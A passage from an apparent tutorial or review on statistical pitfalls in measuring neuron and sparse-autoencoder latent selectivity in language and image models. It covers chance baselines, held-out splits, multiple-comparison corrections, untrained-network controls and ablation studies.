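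OPT's neurons are exactly zero when inactive, so the researchers did not have to choose an activation threshold. They also measured precision on natural text, where most tokens are rare. If a neuron's tokens make up 1 in 10,000 of the text, it can fire on at most about 1 in 200,000 of the other tokens and still pass.

The 5,351 neurons that passed in the 66-billion-parameter model covered more than 10,000 different tokens, though no single layer covered more than about 1,500. Each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers had not. The tokens for one neuron were usually forms of the same word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". Over 80% of the detectors wrote a vector that pointed away from the tokens they detected. Larger models had more detectors, nearly all of them in the first half of the network.

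Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent simple patterns such as individual words, which are few enough that many can have their own neuron, while later layers represent far more concepts than they have neurons. Detecting a token is also easier than recognizing a butterfly, because the current token's identity is an input to the model and an early neuron only has to read it. These token detectors are therefore not evidence that neurons detect abstract concepts as accurately.

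### What the strongest activations leave out

The most common way to interpret a unit is to read the texts that activate it most. This shows only the extreme tail of its responses. For example, about 120,000 images activated the monarch unit in AlexNet, so the 60 that activated it most are about 1 in 2,000.

A unit's strongest activations can come from a different category than the one where its tuning curve is highest. Suppose a unit's activations on French tokens have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and those on German tokens have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. The tuning curve is higher for French. But if the activations are normally distributed, 2.3% of German tokens exceed 12 and only 0.003% of French tokens do, so a list of the 20 strongest activations would probably contain only German tokens.

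The list also depends on how common each category is in the text. U2 responds equally to A and B, but if the corpus contains nine times as much A as B, on average 18 of U2's top 20 activations will come from A, and U2 will look like a unit for A alone.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the apparent meaning of a unit can change completely with the data set. BERT is an older language model from Google that converts text into vectors. They took 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering data set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels, and looked at the coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector for each sentence. In the Quora data, coordinate 221 was highest for questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering data, it was highest for sentences about historical events that began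 with a date. In the novels, it was highest for sentences about people taking objects out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a coordinate, compared with 14% of random sets. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Sets chosen with a random direction contained patterns about as often (82%). A clear theme among a unit's strongest activations is therefore no evidence that the unit is a natural one to study.

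Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The four sources occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ between them. Sentences with similar meanings are also close together in that space. The top ten sentences in a direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Lastly, people see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators found almost three times as many patterns as others.

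These results concern coordinates of the residual stream, which are poor units to begin with, so the problem may be less severe for MLP neurons. The remedy for both is to use several sources of text and look at the whole range of activations, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. They divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single source, 23–30% of the pairs of coordinates and words they tested passed this test, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four sources, but that is still far more than chance would produce across four sources, so some directions have a stable meaning.

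The same approach works for categories. An experimenter can sort the tokens into bands by activation, draw a random sample from each band, and report the share of each sample that belongs to the category. If the top band is 95% French and the next is 30% French, the list of strongest examples omits most of what the unit responds to.

### The 16-of-20 rule for Tamil

*Agaram 2.5B* classifies 112,978 of 258,041 active MLP neurons (44%) as selective for Tamil script, based on their strongest activations. The researchers ran 3,000 passages in Tamil script, 1,000 in Tamil written with Latin letters and 2,000 in English through the model, and found the 20 tokens that activated each neuron most. They counted a neuron as selective if at least 16 of those tokens came from passages in Tamil script. They left out neurons whose strongest activation was very weak for their layer.

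The 16-of-20 rule requires a precision of 80% at a very high threshold. Tamil script made up 45% of the tokens, so if the top 20 were random tokens, about 0.15% of neurons would pass. *Agaram 2.5B* reports a control that used the smallest of the three Gemma 4 models in the comparison, instead of the Tamil model. With random weights, 2.5% of its neurons passed. Tamil script made up 54% of the tokens for Gemma, so 1.5% of neurons would pass by chance. The rest of the 2.5% may come from strong activations that cluster on similar tokens. Either way, chance explains little of the 44%.

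The rule doesn't measure recall. A neuron active on a single Tamil word passes, and so does one strongly active on a few Tamil tokens and moderately active on all English text. The researchers also gave AI labelling agents the contexts that most activated 120 neurons from each model, without naming the model. The agents found one clear function for only 30% of the neurons in the Tamil model, compared with 45–46% in the Gemma models. Many of the Tamil model's neurons responded to pieces of words, such as one syllable that occurs in many words. The agents read English better than Tamil, which may account for part of the gap. But a neuron's strongest activations can all be in one language even if the neuron is responding to something other than the language.

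### Latents that miss their own concept

The examples that activate a unit also leave out the cases where it should have fired and didn't. This matters for sparse-autoencoder latents, which researchers usually name after their strongest examples. Even if those examples are all harmful requests, the latent may not fire on every harmful request.

Tian, Tian and Hu tested this assumption in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the latent, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and measured the share of new texts that also activated it. This share, which they call sensitivity, estimates recall on texts that resemble the latent's own examples, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to describe the concept in words.

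They applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Each latent was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 may have done badly by chance. A latent that fires on 80% of similar texts has a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. Chance can't explain the 23, because such a latent would fire on two or fewer only once in about 13,000 tests.

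To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent, together with texts that did activate it. The judges rated 79% of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the activating ones, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the latent. These latents therefore missed cases that people would count as the same concept.

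In all seven types of autoencoder tested, average sensitivity fell as width increased. The true averages could be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that stopped firing when they shortened the text around an example. These exclusions removed 79% of latents in the widest autoencoders, and the researchers note that the remaining latents may represent simpler concepts.

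One known cause of low recall is absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. The standard test uses first letters, because it is easy to check whether a word starts with S. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a case where the main latent for S fires on seven of ten words that start with S. The latent's recall is 70%, and if other latents fire on the other three words in its place, the absorption score is 30%.

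*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses one version of a test for whether another latent has covered a missed word. The first step is to find the direction in the model's residual stream that indicates the letter, and the latents that best predict the letter. A word counts as fully absorbed if all of these latents are silent and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the word's component in that direction. This separates absorption from cases where the autoencoder has lost the information.

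Absorption probably isn't the only cause. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some latents active on a prompt stopped firing when the prompt was made more specific, for example by adding an adjective. If absorption were the main reason, autoencoders designed to reduce it should have lost noticeably fewer latents, but the pattern was broadly the same for every type of autoencoder. Interference between latents with overlapping directions was also unlikely to explain the size of the effect.

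Errors in the labels can make a latent look worse than it is. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents of image autoencoders to labelled concepts. For birds with orange upper parts, three of the four images it displays for the matched latents showed orange plumage but were labelled negative. The latents were mostly wrong according to the labels, but they did seem to respond to orange birds. The effect is largest for rare concepts. If annotators find only half of the true cases, a perfect detector has a measured precision of 50%.

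*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data. It generates 768-dimensional vectors from 16,384 known features, trains autoencoders on them, and pairs each latent with the feature it matches best. Because the benchmark records which features are present in each vector, it can compute the precision, recall and F1 score of every latent without labelling errors. However, these features follow rules the researchers chose, such as how often each one occurs and which ones occur together, and the features of a real language model may not follow the same rules.

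## Separating selectivity from chance and selection effects

Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on a random fifth of texts, whatever their category, and 0 on the rest. Its mean response is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. The unit isn't tuned to any category, but if an experimenter tests it on 20 categories with 25 texts each, one category will still have the highest mean.

Each category mean has a standard error of 2/√25, or 0.4. If the means are roughly normally distributed, the highest of the 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true mean, at 1.75. The other 19 then average 0.96, so the contrast index is about

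(1.75 − 0.96) / (1.75 + 0.96) = 0.29

U4 scores only 0.24, although it does respond more to one category than to the others. The next table shows how the untuned unit's scores fall as the number of texts grows.

| Texts per category | Highest mean, relative to the true mean | Contrast index | Range index | Treves-Rolls S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +75% | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 100 | +37% | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
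| 400 | +19% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2,500 | +7% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Halving the chance level of the contrast index takes roughly four times as many texts. The chance level of S falls faster because S depends on the variance of the category means, not their standard deviation. Mutual information has a similar upward bias.

The chance level is higher for units that are rarely active. Suppose a sparse-autoencoder latent fires equally strongly on 5 of the 500 texts, chosen at random. Even if all five are in different categories, one of those categories has a mean of 1/25 and the other texts average 4/475, which gives a contrast index of 0.65. If two of the five fall in the same category, the index is 0.85. Latents may therefore score higher than neurons only because they fire less often.

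### The best of hundreds of thousands

Researchers often search a whole model for its most selective units, which raises the scores further. If all 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B behaved like the untuned unit, the highest contrast index among them would be above 0.5 with 25 texts per category.

Small samples make high d-primes much more likely to arise by chance. Suppose the experimenter has five sentences about Paris and five about other things, and none of the neurons has anything to do with Paris. If activations are normally distributed, about one neuron in 240,000 will still have a d-prime above 6.3, because its means happen to be far apart and its spread happens to be tiny. The same fraction of neurons will have a d-prime above 1.6 with twenty sentences in each group, and above 0.65 with a hundred.

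Wu and colleagues measured this effect for neurons selective for single concepts, in one model that they call representative. D-prime was about 6 on the sentences used to find the neurons and about 2 on other sentences. That is a fall of about two-thirds, though they describe it as roughly halving. Several concepts also scored below the null for pseudo-concepts, which are arbitrary groupings treated as if they were real concepts.

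A d-prime of 2 is still a large difference. If the responses are bell-shaped, a threshold midway between the two means would classify 84% of sentences correctly. But an average of 2 could mean that some concepts have a genuinely selective neuron and others have none, so researchers should report the held-out score for each concept.

Part of the fall may not be due to luck. A neuron that responds to the word "Eiffel" would score well on sentences about the Eiffel Tower and badly on sentences about the Paris Métro. Its response is real but narrower than its label, and testing on held-out sentences reveals this too.

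### Choosing on one split and scoring on another

The remedy is to split the texts into two halves, choose the unit and its preferred category on the first half, and compute the index on the second half with that category fixed. For an untuned unit, the held-out contrast index averages about zero and is often negative. Swapping the halves and averaging the two scores uses all the data. If the halves give different preferred categories, the preference is probably unstable.

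Each text has to stay on the same side of the split as its translations and paraphrases, or the second half will be partly a copy of the first. The halves should also differ in whatever respect the claim is meant to generalize over. If an experimenter splits the numbers 1 to 40 at random, 17 may fall in one half and 16 and 18 in the other. Any smooth curve will then score well on both halves, even if it doesn't hold in other sentence frames. Splitting by frame would test whether it does. Held-out data can't correct a biased search criterion, such as the linear correlation that favoured monotonic number neurons.

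Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search, including the choice of unit and category, shows what score chance would produce. The labels should be shuffled only among texts that match in other respects. With translated sentences, for example, the experimenter shuffles the language labels among the translations of each sentence, so every shuffled "language" covers the same topics. If topic or length differs between categories, shuffling across all the texts would remove those differences too, and a unit that responds to topic could appear selective for language.

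### Correcting for the number of tests

At a threshold of p < 0.01, about 2,400 of 240,000 unrelated neurons will pass. There are several ways to allow for this.

If the experimenter used the first half of the data to choose a single unit, one test on the second half needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Testing the top 30 units needs a correction for 30 tests, not 240,000.

Holm's procedure keeps the probability of even one false positive below a chosen level α. With m tests, the smallest p-value has to be below α/m, the next below α/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. Kononov and colleagues used it with α = 0.01 on their 250-unit networks, comparing each unit's mutual information with 10,000 shuffled versions. With one test per unit, the first threshold is 0.00004. Counting how many of 10,000 shuffles exceed the real score can't give a p-value that low. That would require about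 25,000 shuffles, or a smooth distribution fitted to fewer.

For a whole language model, counting the shuffles that beat each neuron's real index would take millions of shuffles per neuron. A few hundred are enough if we record only the highest index among all the units in each shuffle. If a unit's real index is higher than 95% of these maxima, it is significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of units tested. This works best when the units' scores have similar chance levels, because otherwise the rarely active units determine the maximum.

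The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict option for listing many candidate units. It limits the expected share of false positives among the units selected, so a list of 1,000 neurons at a 5% level should contain at most about 50 false positives.

### Intervals over texts

The usual way to compute an interval for an index is the bootstrap. The experimenter randomly draws as many texts as the original sample contains, with replacement, recomputes the index, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The preferred category should stay fixed, because choosing it again in every resample would bring back the upward bias.

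Resampling single tokens makes the interval too narrow because tokens from the same text are not independent. If a sample has N tokens in texts of length T, and any two tokens in a text have activations with correlation ρ, the data are worth only about

N / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. For 100 texts of 500 tokens and a ρ of 0.1, this is about 980 tokens instead of 50,000, so the correct interval is about seven times as wide.

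The right unit to resample depends on the claim. Wu and colleagues resampled sentences when they compared the effects of ablating neurons for two languages, and concepts when they drew conclusions about concepts in general. Their held-out set for ablation had only 12 sentences per language, which is too few to represent a language well, however many times they are resampled.

### Why significance is cheap

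As with the t statistic, a large enough sample makes nearly any difference significant. In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the inputs to MLP neurons' nonlinearities differed across word-frequency bands of tokens. They used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. In five Pythia models, 62% to 68% of neurons showed a difference at p < 0.01.

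Only about 1% of neurons should pass p < 0.01 by chance, so most of these differences are probably real, but they could still be tiny. With four categories and 100 independent samples in total, a label has to explain about 11% of a neuron's variance to reach that threshold. With 10,000 samples, it only has to explain about 0.11%. The bands also contain different words, so a neuron that responds to almost any property of words will probably differ between them.

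Other results in the same study suggest that the models don't process the bands separately. The researchers took the residual-stream vector at the last position of one prompt and put it into a prompt from another band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

The study also includes a careful test that detected a very small effect. For connections that appeared in two of their circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared how each connection's importance was spread over token positions. They tested for differences between bands by shuffling the band labels only within each run of the circuit search. The p-value was 0.0001 in four of the five models, but the average similarity was only 0.002 to 0.006 lower between bands than within them, on a scale where 1 means identical.

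An effect size such as d-prime, AUC or variance explained can show that statistically significant selectivity is weak. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulated networks of excitatory and inhibitory cells with random connections. On average, about 36% of the excitatory cells were significantly selective for the choice in a decision task, but the average AUC was only 0.04 away from the chance level of 0.5. For normally distributed responses, that corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.14, and guessing the choice with the best threshold would be correct only 53% of the time.

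Effect sizes should have confidence intervals. A d-prime of 0.14 with an interval from 0.10 to 0.18 is a reliable but trivial difference. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 1.5, the difference is not significant, but the unit could still be strongly selective.

### What each baseline rules out

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the experiment on a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the model's activations correlated at p < 0.05 with whether the review was positive.

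A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, but not a second result, in which a simple classifier predicted sentiment from the random network's activations better than chance. This is probably because a random network still passes on some information about which words a sentence contains. The classifier's accuracy is therefore real, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything. One has to compare the trained network with a random one to tell whether such accuracy comes from training.

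| Baseline | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The score came from luck and the size of the search | Whether script, length or topic explains the difference |
| Invented concepts | The same search finds a "selective" unit for any group of texts | Whether the real concept differs from the invented ones in some irrelevant way |
| Random neurons | Most neurons in the model have the property | Whether the neuron axes are special |
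| Random directions | Any axis in the layer has the property | Whether the property comes from training |
| Untrained network | The text and the architecture produce the property by themselves | Whether the model uses the unit |

A baseline is fair only if it is chosen by the same search as the neuron. The most selective of 240,000 neurons should be compared with the most selective of 240,000 random directions, not with a typical random direction.

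Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from the coordinates of the layers' output vectors. As a control, they gave every word a random tag, which a classifier can learn only by memorizing words. With all 9,984 coordinates of BERT, accuracy was 96% for the real tags and about 82% for the random ones. With the 400 most useful coordinates, it was still 96% for the real tags but fell to about 64% for the random ones. The classifier could therefore memorize less from the selected coordinates, though much of its accuracy on the real tags could still come from recognizing individual words.

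Durrani and colleagues also set all but a fifth of the coordinates to zero, keeping either the top fifth or a random fifth. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 90% with the top fifth and 28% with a random fifth. For a harder task, labelling each word's syntactic role in the sentence, it was 75% and 71%. They conclude that the information for complex tasks is spread across the network. An experimenter who looked only at the top fifth might have wrongly inferred that those coordinates were specialized for syntax.

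*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that residual-stream coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with partly random baselines. One baseline fixed each latent's input direction at a random value and trained only its threshold and output vector. Others fixed the output vectors at random values or kept them close to their random starting values. The baselines scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. On a test of how well individual latents match known concepts, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72.

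The size of the autoencoders may help to explain this, because with 73,728 latents for Gemma, some random directions are likely to line up fairly well with almost any concept. The baseline that kept output vectors close to their starting values is also only partly random. It required a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting vector, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to it. The comparison is good evidence that high scores don't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, but it doesn't show that the trained latents are arbitrary.

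### Selectivity without training

A study of an image network trained to recognize objects reported that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer were selective for the number of dots in a picture. The researchers tested 16 numbers in three visual styles, with seven images for each combination. A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed between numbers at p < 0.01 and neither style nor its interaction with number had a significant effect.

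Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, found that 12.8% of the units passed the same test when the network had random weights. In the trained network, the share that passed fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. They conclude that the original finding came from using too few images.

The result for random weights is strong evidence that the selectivity didn't come from learning to recognize objects. The explanation by sample size is less convincing, because only about 1% of units should pass by chance. Many of the units probably did respond to something that changes with the number of dots. The criterion also required that style have no significant effect, which is harder to satisfy with more images because even slight effects become significant. The fall to zero may therefore mean that the units were sensitive to style, not that they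 ignored number. The test can still detect number-selective units, since about 60% of units passed with 100 images per combination in a network that Zhang and Wu trained to count.

The random network also had smooth, single-peaked tuning curves similar to those of neurons in monkeys. These curves were averages over units with the same preferred number, which guarantees a peak at that number even for pure noise. The curves probably fall gradually on either side because a picture of 16 dots looks more like a picture of 18 than a picture of 2. A fairer method would use one set of images to find each unit's preferred number and another to draw the curve.

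In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to judge which tokens activated the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger Pythia models, its judgments were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones.

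Latents from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, and the descriptions then worked hardly better than chance. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems to be enough to produce token-selective latents, so a claim that training created a token detector needs an untrained network for comparison.

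Different ways of making an untrained network can give different results. Heap and colleagues found that redrawing the weights with the trained model's means and variances gave results closer to the trained model's than using its starting weights did. They also tried keeping the trained word vectors and redrawing all the other weights, which helps to show whether a property is already in those vectors.

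Other kinds of selectivity do depend on training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity in ResNet-50, an image classifier, rose sharply during the first pass through the training data. In *Agaram 2.5B*, few neurons passed the test for Tamil script when the weights were random.

### A checklist for published claims

1. How many categories and texts did the researchers use, and what would an untuned unit with the same spread and firing rate have scored?
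2. How many units, layers and definitions of the category did they try before choosing this one?
3. Did they choose the unit and its preferred category on different texts from those used for the score, with translations and paraphrases kept together?
4. If they shuffled the labels, did they stay within matched groups and repeat the whole search each time?
5. Did they correct for all the units they tested, or test only a few chosen in advance?
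6. Does the interval come from resampling texts, or concepts if the claim is about concepts in general?
7. Is there an effect size, and would the difference still matter if the p-value were left out?
8. Does the baseline fit the claim? "The model learned this" needs an untrained network, and "this neuron is special" needs random neurons or directions that went through the same search.
9. How many of the units or concepts failed on held-out data, and do the published examples come from the ones that passed?

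## Whether a selective unit matters to the model's behaviour

A unit that passes every check on this list responds mainly to its category, but its tuning curve shows only what makes it active, not how its activation affects the model. A neuron active only on French text, for example, may not help the model to predict French, because the effect of its activation depends on its output weights and on what later layers do with the result.

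Later layers may not use the information a selective unit carries. Wu and colleagues gave 17 models the names of 45 cities and used a linear formula to estimate each city's latitude and longitude from the residual-stream vector. On held-out cities, the estimates explained between 43% and 68% of the variance. The vectors therefore contain approximate information about the cities' locations. But the researchers changed nothing inside the models, so the experiment can't show that the models use this information to answer geography questions.

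A useful unit can appear unimportant when other units do the same job. Suppose three units respond only to French, and each adds 2 to the model's log-odds of a French next word over an English one. The table shows what happens as an experimenter ablates them.

| Units ablated | Log-odds | Probability of the French word | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.016 |
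| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

Together, the three units account for the model's whole preference for French. But ablating any one of them raises the loss by only 0.016, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time might conclude that none matters. Measuring accuracy instead of loss would make their effect even harder to detect, because the model favours the French word until all three units are ablated.

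Unselective units can matter too. If later layers identify the category by combining many units like U3, whose mean differs for every category, ablating the few highly selective units will have little effect on the model's behaviour.

### Selectivity and ablation damage in image classifiers

Researchers first tested the link between selectivity and importance systematically in image networks. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and compared the rise in test loss with each unit's contrast index. In a small network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, zeroing highly selective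 units did no more damage than zeroing unselective ones.

The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the convolutional networks, selectivity rose with depth, while ablation did the most damage in early layers. Those two trends would produce a negative correlation across the whole network even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within every layer, so it is safer to compare units in the same layer.

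The choice of index doesn't explain the weak correlations, because Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information. They also compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. Batch normalization lowered the units' selectivity, raised their mutual information with the class, and made the networks more robust to the ablation of many units. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful. This comparison is weaker evidence than the ablations, because batch normalization changes much else about how a network learns. They cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, and that selectivity for features might behave differently.

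Zhou and colleagues replied later in 2018 that overall performance can hide damage to particular classes. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Zhou's group found that ablating class-selective units lowered accuracy on some classes but often raised it on others enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. With ten equally common classes, for example, a gain of 2 percentage points on each of nine classes cancels a loss of 18 on the tenth. With 1,000 equally common classes, losing all ability to recognize one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

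This reply supports the view that selective units affect the model's behaviour. It also suggests that a unit's tuning curve is an unreliable guide to its function, because the class on which performance fell was not always the one the unit preferred.

Redundancy may also explain the weak correlations. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which Amjad and colleagues confirmed the results for single units, but when they ablated units cumulatively, they found signs that selectivity was beneficial. Dropout, a common training technique, can encourage redundancy. It switches off a random fraction of units at each step, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand this by copying information into several directions. Their digit classifiers trained with dropout lost little training accuracy until the ablated fraction exceeded the dropout fraction.

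### Training for or against selectivity

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit present. It can show whether the finished network relies on the unit, but not whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed the training objective of image classifiers to

loss = classification error − α × mean contrast index

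where the classification error is the usual cross-entropy. They averaged the contrast index over the units in each layer and then over layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be selective for classes. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and data | Mean contrast index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (no penalty) | 51.6% |
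| | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| | 0.12 | No significant difference from 51.6% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| | Reduced by a factor of about 20 | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of 5 | 0.5 points lower |
| | Reduced by a factor of 10 | About 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell significantly even at the smallest positive α tested, and dropped to about 25% at an α of 5. Most units were still active on at least 80% of images at settings where accuracy had already fallen, so silent units don't explain the damage, although a network could raise its contrast index by keeping most units silent on most images.

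A network could also avoid the penalty by rotating its selectivity away from the unit axes, just as rotating U1 and U2 gave units with different tuning. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations fell as the penalty grew stronger, so rotation wasn't the whole explanation. But they remained more selective than single units, and their selectivity hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks may have kept some class-selective directions close to the output.

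These experiments show that an image classifier can perform well with little class selectivity in its units, but an ordinary classifier may still depend on the selective units it has learned. The penalty also applied only to selectivity for whole classes, so units could still respond selectively to an edge or texture that many classes share. Language models might differ, because they predict tens of thousands of tokens and many of their neurons respond to particular words.

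### From the sentiment neuron to language-selective units

The early evidence from text networks was mixed. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest ablated the sentiment neuron that Radford and colleagues had reported in 2017. Leavitt and Morcos describe the effects on performance as equivocal. They also describe a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues, in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos find these results hard to reconcile, but a network may compensate more easily for losing a single neuron than for losing a group. The two studies also examined different networks and properties.

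AlKhamissi and colleagues obtained a much larger effect by ablating groups of units. In ten models, they set the most language-selective 0.125% to 1% of residual-stream coordinates to zero and tested the models on three collections of language tasks. As a control, they ablated the same number of units chosen at random from the rest, repeating the draw three times for each model.

Ablating language-selective units amounting to 0.125% of the total (about 164 in a model with 131,072) lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 0.1 for random units. The intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". With 1% of its units ablated, Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" when the units were language-selective, but completed the sentence normally when they were random.

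This is strong evidence that the selected units matter more than typical units, but weaker evidence that they matter because they are selective for language. The control matched the number of units but not their layers or the size of their activations. Setting a residual-stream coordinate to zero erases everything that earlier layers have added to it, and some coordinates have much larger values than others. If the selected units include more of these large coordinates, ablating them would do more damage regardless of what they represent. A stricter control would draw random units from the same layers with similar average magnitudes.

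The study also can't show that the damage is confined to language. A person with damage to the brain's language areas may still be able to do arithmetic, and researchers can test this without words. But AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model without its language-selective units can't understand the instructions for any task. The models' performance fell far more on judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a review is positive than on two tests of inference. The researchers suggest that the inference tests rely on other units, but the models may also have had less accuracy to lose on those tests.

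They then looked for units specialized for reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs. They identified the reasoning units by comparing responses to hard and easy arithmetic problems, and the belief units by comparing responses to stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Of the ten models, only three showed the expected pattern for reasoning, in which ablation hurt performance most on the hardest mathematics problems, and only four showed specialization for beliefs. The negative results may partly reflect poor selection, because with only ten stories of each kind and so many units, many of the highest t statistics will be due to chance.

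### Units for grammatical agreement

A narrower category makes it easier to test what a group of units does. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) tested 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps".

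They used half of the pairs to find the 1% of residual-stream coordinates whose magnitude was most reliably higher for the grammatical sentences. After ablating these units, they tested the model on the other half, counting a pair as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units ablated | Replacement value | Selected units | Random units |
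|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.9 | 5.8 |

In one study, ablating the selected 1% of units did about 4.5 times as much damage as ablating a random 1%. At 5%, the ratio was only 1.2. Ablating that many units harms the model whichever units they are, so a large ablation is a poor test of specialization.

The replacement value also made a large difference to the random-unit control. For the mean ablation, Kryvosheieva and colleagues seem to have used one average over all units and layers, instead of each unit's own mean. In five of the models this average was almost zero, so mean ablation was nearly equivalent to zero ablation. The extra damage from ablating random units therefore probably came from the other two models, GPT-2 and Gemma. Each unit's own mean would be a better replacement, because a value typical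 of the whole network may be very unusual for a particular unit.

The results also varied between models. Ablating the selected 1% of units lowered accuracy by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent. The evidence that these units matter is therefore much stronger for Gemma and Mistral than for DeepSeek.

When the researchers repeated the search on two separate halves of the data, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon. But across the 67 phenomena, the correlation between this overlap and ablation damage was 0.16, which was not significant. A unit can therefore respond reliably to a property without the model depending on it.

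The study's main finding is that different kinds of agreement share units. Pairs of phenomena from different kinds of agreement, such as subject–verb ("the cats sleep") and determiner–noun ("these cats"), shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, while two random selections of 1% of units would share about 1%. Agreement phenomena shared only 6% to 8% of their units with other kinds of grammar. In Gemma, the units for subject–verb agreement also overlapped more between languages with similar syntax, with a correlation of 0.46 over pairs drawn from 57 languages.

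Some of this overlap may come from a general response to odd sentences. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units they found this way shared 13% with the agreement units, slightly below the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement, 15%.

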